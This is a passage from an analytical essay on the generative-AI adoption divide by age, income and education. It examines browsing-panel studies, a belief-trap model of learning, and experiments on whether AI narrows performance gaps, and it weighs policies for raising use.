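The finding that old households responded half as strongly is also uncertain. It is significant only at the 10 percent level, and the part of the gap due to their weaker response had shrunk from 0.59 to 0.12 points by the end of 2024. The evidence is stronger for regular use, defined in the draft as repeated use in consecutive months. Old households' response on this measure was 69 percent weaker in mid-2024, and the difference was still large at the end of the year.

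Exposure was unlikely to explain much of the age and income gaps, because it accounts for only about a tenth of adoption overall. Multiplying average exposure by the average response gives 0.9 percentage points, while 8.9 percent of households had tried ChatGPT by mid-2024. The March paper leaves the decomposition out of its section on adoption, but its figures are similar. By a rough calculation from those figures, differences in exposure account for about 0.3 points of the 13.5-point age gap and 0.2 points of the 7-point income gap.

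Exposure also does not fully measure what a household could gain, because it is a share of browsing time. Suppose two households each have 20 percent exposure, but one is online two hours a week and the other twenty. The first spends 24 minutes a week on sites that ChatGPT could largely replace, and the second spends four hours. The second household has much more reason to try ChatGPT. If older or poorer households spent less time at the computer, the decomposition would not capture that reason for the gap.

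Familiarity with technology seems to matter more than age or income. By the end of 2024, households that had visited the programming site Stack Overflow were 24 percentage points more likely to have tried ChatGPT than other households. In mid-2024 they also responded nearly five times as strongly to exposure. But programmers had both an unusually good reason to try ChatGPT and the confidence to do so, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

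### Trying it once and coming back

The November draft also shows at what stage the groups began to differ. The last column below, calculated from the published rates, shows what share of the households that had tried ChatGPT by the end of 2024 became regular users.

| | Ever tried (%) | Regular users (%) | Regular users among those who tried (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 10.5 | 4.6 | 44 |
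| Middle income | 12.4 | 5.5 | 44 |
| High income | 17.6 | 8.0 | 45 |
| Young | 19.6 | 9.5 | 48 |
| Middle-aged | 17.2 | 7.8 | 45 |
| Old | 9.2 | 3.8 | 41 |

Low-income households that tried ChatGPT came back about as often as high-income ones. The income gap in regular use arose almost entirely because fewer low-income households tried it in the first place. These figures therefore offer little support for Stanford's claim that wealthier households were more likely to keep using ChatGPT, though households earning more than $200,000 a year may differ from the rest of the high-income group.

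Older households were somewhat less likely to return to ChatGPT after trying it. But if they had returned as often as young ones, the age gap in regular use would have shrunk only from 5.7 to about 5.0 percentage points. Across both age and income groups, most people who didn't use ChatGPT regularly had never opened it on that computer.

### Awareness, cost and belief

USC Marshall reports that lack of awareness is not the main reason for low adoption, because awareness of ChatGPT is so high. SIEPR makes the same inference and concludes that older and lower-income people need policies to help them engage with the technology. Neither article gives awareness figures by age or income, and browsing records can't show what people have heard of.

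The inference also doesn't distinguish between having heard of ChatGPT and knowing what it can do. Someone may know it from the news as a program that writes students' essays without realizing that it can explain a letter from their insurer. If many people knew the name but not the uses, you would expect a gap to open at the first visit.

Every household in the study was already online and ChatGPT has a free version, so neither the lack of a device nor the price of a subscription is likely to explain why someone never opened the site. Privacy worries probably matter less in this panel than in the country as a whole, because its members had agreed to be tracked. Other possible reasons include a lack of need, confidence or trust, but the records don't show which of these applied.

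Another possibility is that people misjudge how useful a chatbot would be. *Learning to Adopt Generative AI* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studied the browsing of several thousand people in the six months after ChatGPT's release. In its model, people start with a belief about how useful ChatGPT is, and each use gives them imperfect evidence about whether they were right. The researchers estimated how much each group benefited from a typical use and how quickly it revised its beliefs, based on people's decisions about whether to use ChatGPT.

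People with no college education gained more from each use than people with some college education, but revised their beliefs more slowly. Younger people gained more from each use and learned faster than older people. The same was true of men compared with women, and of people in occupations where generative AI is more useful compared with other workers.

Slow learning can leave people in what Ma and colleagues call a "belief trap": they underestimate ChatGPT, so they don't use it and never find out that they were wrong. Suppose two people each believe that ChatGPT would save them five minutes per question, when it would save ten, and neither thinks it worth using for less than six. Both try it once out of curiosity. The fast learner raises their estimate halfway to ten, to seven and a half minutes, and keeps using it. The slow learner raises theirs only a tenth of the way, to five and a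 half, and stops, although two more tries would have brought it above six.

The trap is only partly consistent with the income gap. If poorer people were more likely to give up after a disappointing start, a smaller share of those who tried ChatGPT should have become regular users, but the November figures show almost no difference between income groups. Low expectations could still have kept poorer people from trying it. Income is also not the same as education, and the low-income group includes many students.

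### When staying away makes sense

In Blank and colleagues' model, not using ChatGPT is always a reasonable choice, because a household stays away only when learning the tool would take more time than it saves. The case for encouraging more people to use it therefore needs support from outside the model, such as evidence that people misjudge what the tool would do for them.

The evidence that non-users are missing out is weaker for older people than for people with less education. Ma and colleagues found that older people got less out of each use. In the browsing study, many of the sites people visited around their ChatGPT use were for coursework, which few retirees do. A retired couple who enjoy spending an afternoon comparing hotels lose little by not having a chatbot do it in a minute. But people without a college education seem to have gained more per use than others, so they are more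 likely to be missing out when they don't use it.

Ma and colleagues inferred these gains from what people chose to do, without measuring whether the answers were any good. The results also come from ChatGPT's first six months. The tool has since become much more capable, so it may now offer older people more.

### Whether poorer adopters gained more or less

UCLA Anderson Review says non-adopters, who tended to be older and poorer, "missed out on additional leisure browsing". This assumes that they would have gained what adopters gained. The March paper has separate IV estimates for each group, which should help test this. In the table, the multiples and rough intervals come from the published estimates and t-statistics. The last column is not in the paper. It applies the paper's efficiency formula to each group, assuming that ChatGPT did not improve leisure and that every group divides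 extra time online in the same way.

| | Leisure time, multiple | Rough 95 percent interval | Productive time, multiple | Scaled efficiency gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 93 | 7 to 1,200 | 2.4 | 790 |
| Middle income | 2.0 | 0.23 to 18 | 0.83 | 96 |
| High income | 1.8 | 0.16 to 22 | 0.76 | 99 |
| Young | 10.8 | 0.28 to 420 | 0.20 | 2,350 |
| Middle-aged | 3.4 | 0.62 to 19 | 0.58 | 300 |
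| Old | 3.9 | 0.22 to 68 | 10.0 | −75 |

If the estimates are taken literally, low-income adopters multiplied their online leisure by 93 (an estimate of 4.530 in logarithms), while the estimate for high-income adopters (0.614) is not significantly different from zero. On this reading, ChatGPT would seem to benefit the poor much more than the rich.

A 93-fold increase is not credible, though. A household that started with two hours of online leisure a week would end up with 186, more than the 168 hours in a week. Even the low end of the interval is a sevenfold increase. The estimate probably reflects some other difference between more and less exposed low-income households, such as how many were students who had finished their courses by 2024, or how many started with very little leisure browsing.

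The difference between the low-income and high-income estimates would, on its own, be barely statistically significant at the usual level. But the paper reports seven outcomes for each of six groups, so a few striking differences could appear by chance. The young group has only 6,924 households and an F-statistic of 11, barely above the usual threshold. The estimates also exclude any saved time that people spent offline, so a larger rise in online leisure doesn't necessarily mean a larger benefit.

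The results for older households don't fit the claim that ChatGPT made households more efficient. Their total time online rose to about 29 times its earlier level and their productive time to 10 times, although the estimate for productive time is only weakly significant. By the paper's formula, ChatGPT would have made them far less efficient. They may have taken on many more tasks once each became easier, but a tenfold increase is too large to accept without more evidence.

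The shares of browsing time give Blank and colleagues better evidence. Leisure's share rose by 41 points among low-income adopters, 26 among middle-income adopters and 30 among high-income adopters. All three increases are statistically significant, which supports the conclusion that adopters at every income level shifted toward leisure. But the confidence intervals overlap too widely to establish which group gained most.

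### AI as an equalizer

Much of the concern about the divide arises because people hope AI could narrow older inequalities. Blank told SIEPR that people talk of a "PhD in their pocket", which would give less-educated workers abilities that used to take years of study. In *The GenAI Divide* (Waikar, 2026), Blank gives the example of learning a marketable skill, such as coding, without formal education. He argues that more equal use at home would spread the gains more equally.

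Workplace experiments give this hope some support, because less productive workers often gained the most. But those experiments compared people in the same job, whom an employer had already selected for similar skills. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) compared people with different levels of education on the same task.

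They recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina between September and November 2025. The less-educated group had finished high school but completed less than half of a further degree, while the more-educated group had completed more than half. Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss, studied several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. Some participants, chosen at random, had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 built into the screen. Participants could earn up to about $18 in gift cards for good answers.

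The researchers measured scores in standard deviations (SD), where one SD is the typical spread of scores among the less-educated participants without AI.

| | Less educated | More educated |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from AI (SD) | 1.242 | 0.834 |

Without AI, the more-educated group scored 0.548 SD higher than the less-educated group. If scores follow a bell curve, the average more-educated participant would beat about 71 percent of the less-educated group. AI closed about three quarters of the gap, reducing it to 0.139 SD. In the chat logs, both groups got a lot of help, but more-educated participants wrote more detailed requests and organized their work with the assistant somewhat better, which may explain why some of the gap remained.

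People could have scored well by handing the task over to the assistant, so Cruces and colleagues took it away immediately afterwards and asked everyone to explain the root cause of the problem and recall details of the case. Less-educated participants who had used AI scored 0.171 SD higher than those who had not, so they had kept a small part of their gain. They still scored 0.200 SD below more-educated participants who had also used AI. People who had used the assistant heavily and also put effort into the task themselves did best in the follow-up, but they chose how hard to work, so effort may not be the cause.

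This is good evidence that AI can narrow a performance gap on a writing and reasoning task. It is weaker evidence about learning, because the follow-up came minutes later and covered the same case. Anand and Idan, in *Generative AI And The Productivity Divide*, tested learning more directly by randomly assigning people to study a technical subject with either a language model or traditional resources. Those with the model performed better on average. Neither experiment is about household chores, and the Argentine one included nobody over 45, so it provides no evidence about the largest gap in the browsing data.

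Results from other settings are less encouraging. Cruces and colleagues describe a field experiment in which Kenyan entrepreneurs received an AI business assistant. The assistant had no significant effect on average revenue or profit, but entrepreneurs who had been doing well gained and those who had been doing badly lost. In a university debating competition, stronger students gained more from AI than weaker ones.

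The tasks may explain the difference. In the Argentine experiment, people had all the information they needed, and the assistant's draft could be a good answer without changes. The Kenyan entrepreneurs had to decide which advice suited their own businesses, and the debaters had to respond to an opponent. At home, drafting a complaint to a landlord resembles the Argentine task, while deciding whether to take a chatbot's advice on a debt is closer to the Kenyan one.

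In *No Great Equalizer*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2023) concluded from an experiment with British participants that AI was not a great equalizer. Cruces and colleagues point out that in a later version, people with more education did no better than others when working without AI. That left no education gap for AI to close, so the two experiments don't directly contradict each other.

### Why equal access is not enough

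An experiment gives both groups the same access to AI, but outside the laboratory more-educated and richer people use it more. The next table shows how much this matters by keeping the gains from the Argentine experiment and changing only the share of each group that uses AI. The middle rows use the adoption rates for low-income and high-income households in the browsing data at the end of 2024, and for lower-income and upper-income adults in Pew's February 2026 survey. The table is an illustration, because it applies results for education groups in Argentina to income groups in the United States.

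| Less educated using AI (%) | More educated using AI (%) | Gap between group averages (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 13 | 20 | 0.55 |
| 41 | 66 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.14 |

With the 2024 rates, AI leaves the gap unchanged, because less-educated users gain more each but are fewer in number. With the 2026 rates, the gap grows slightly, even though each less-educated user gains 50% more than a more-educated one. AI would narrow the gap only if the share of less-educated people using it were more than about two thirds of the share among the more educated.

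Narrower gaps in performance also do not necessarily lead to narrower gaps in income, and Lichtinger questions that inference in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*. Cruces and colleagues add that how AI affects workers' prospects depends on how employers assign tasks and who has access to AI.

Widespread use of AI reduces its benefit for some household tasks but not others. A correct tax return is worth just as much to a family if the neighbors file one too. A polished cover letter helps less once every applicant has one, because applicants compete for the same job. Users then gain little over each other, but people who don't use AI fall behind.

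### What might raise use

In their November draft, Blank and colleagues suggest raising use in two ways: guiding people to chatbots from websites where a chatbot would help, and offering training, technology lessons or subsidies to groups that use AI less, such as older households. The March paper keeps the second suggestion, and USC Marshall mentions digital literacy programs and access initiatives. The researchers did not test any of these measures.

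Blank, Schubert and Zhang's own decomposition gives reason to doubt that guiding people from particular websites would narrow the age gap much. If old households had matched young ones in both exposure and response in mid-2024, the gap would have fallen only from 6.8 to about 5.9 points. Subsidies may also do little when the basic version is free. They might help people who already use a chatbot get a better one, but not people who have never opened one.

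Training has somewhat better support. Ma and colleagues simulated programs that give people more experience with generative AI, and found that these made the belief trap less common and reduced the differences between groups. But they didn't test a real course, and their result depends on the model being right about why people don't use generative AI. An hour of guided practice might change the mind of someone who underestimates a chatbot, but not if they have no use for one.

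Cruces and colleagues gave real access to AI to people chosen at random, but they measured how well participants performed, not whether they would choose to use AI at home. Participants had the assistant on their screen and could earn a payment. To find out whether training or free access changes habits, researchers would have to offer either one to some people at random and check months later who was still using AI.

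Such a trial should also measure whether the new users are better off. The weaker Kenyan entrepreneurs with access to an AI assistant ended up worse off than those without it, so a program could get more people to use AI without helping them.
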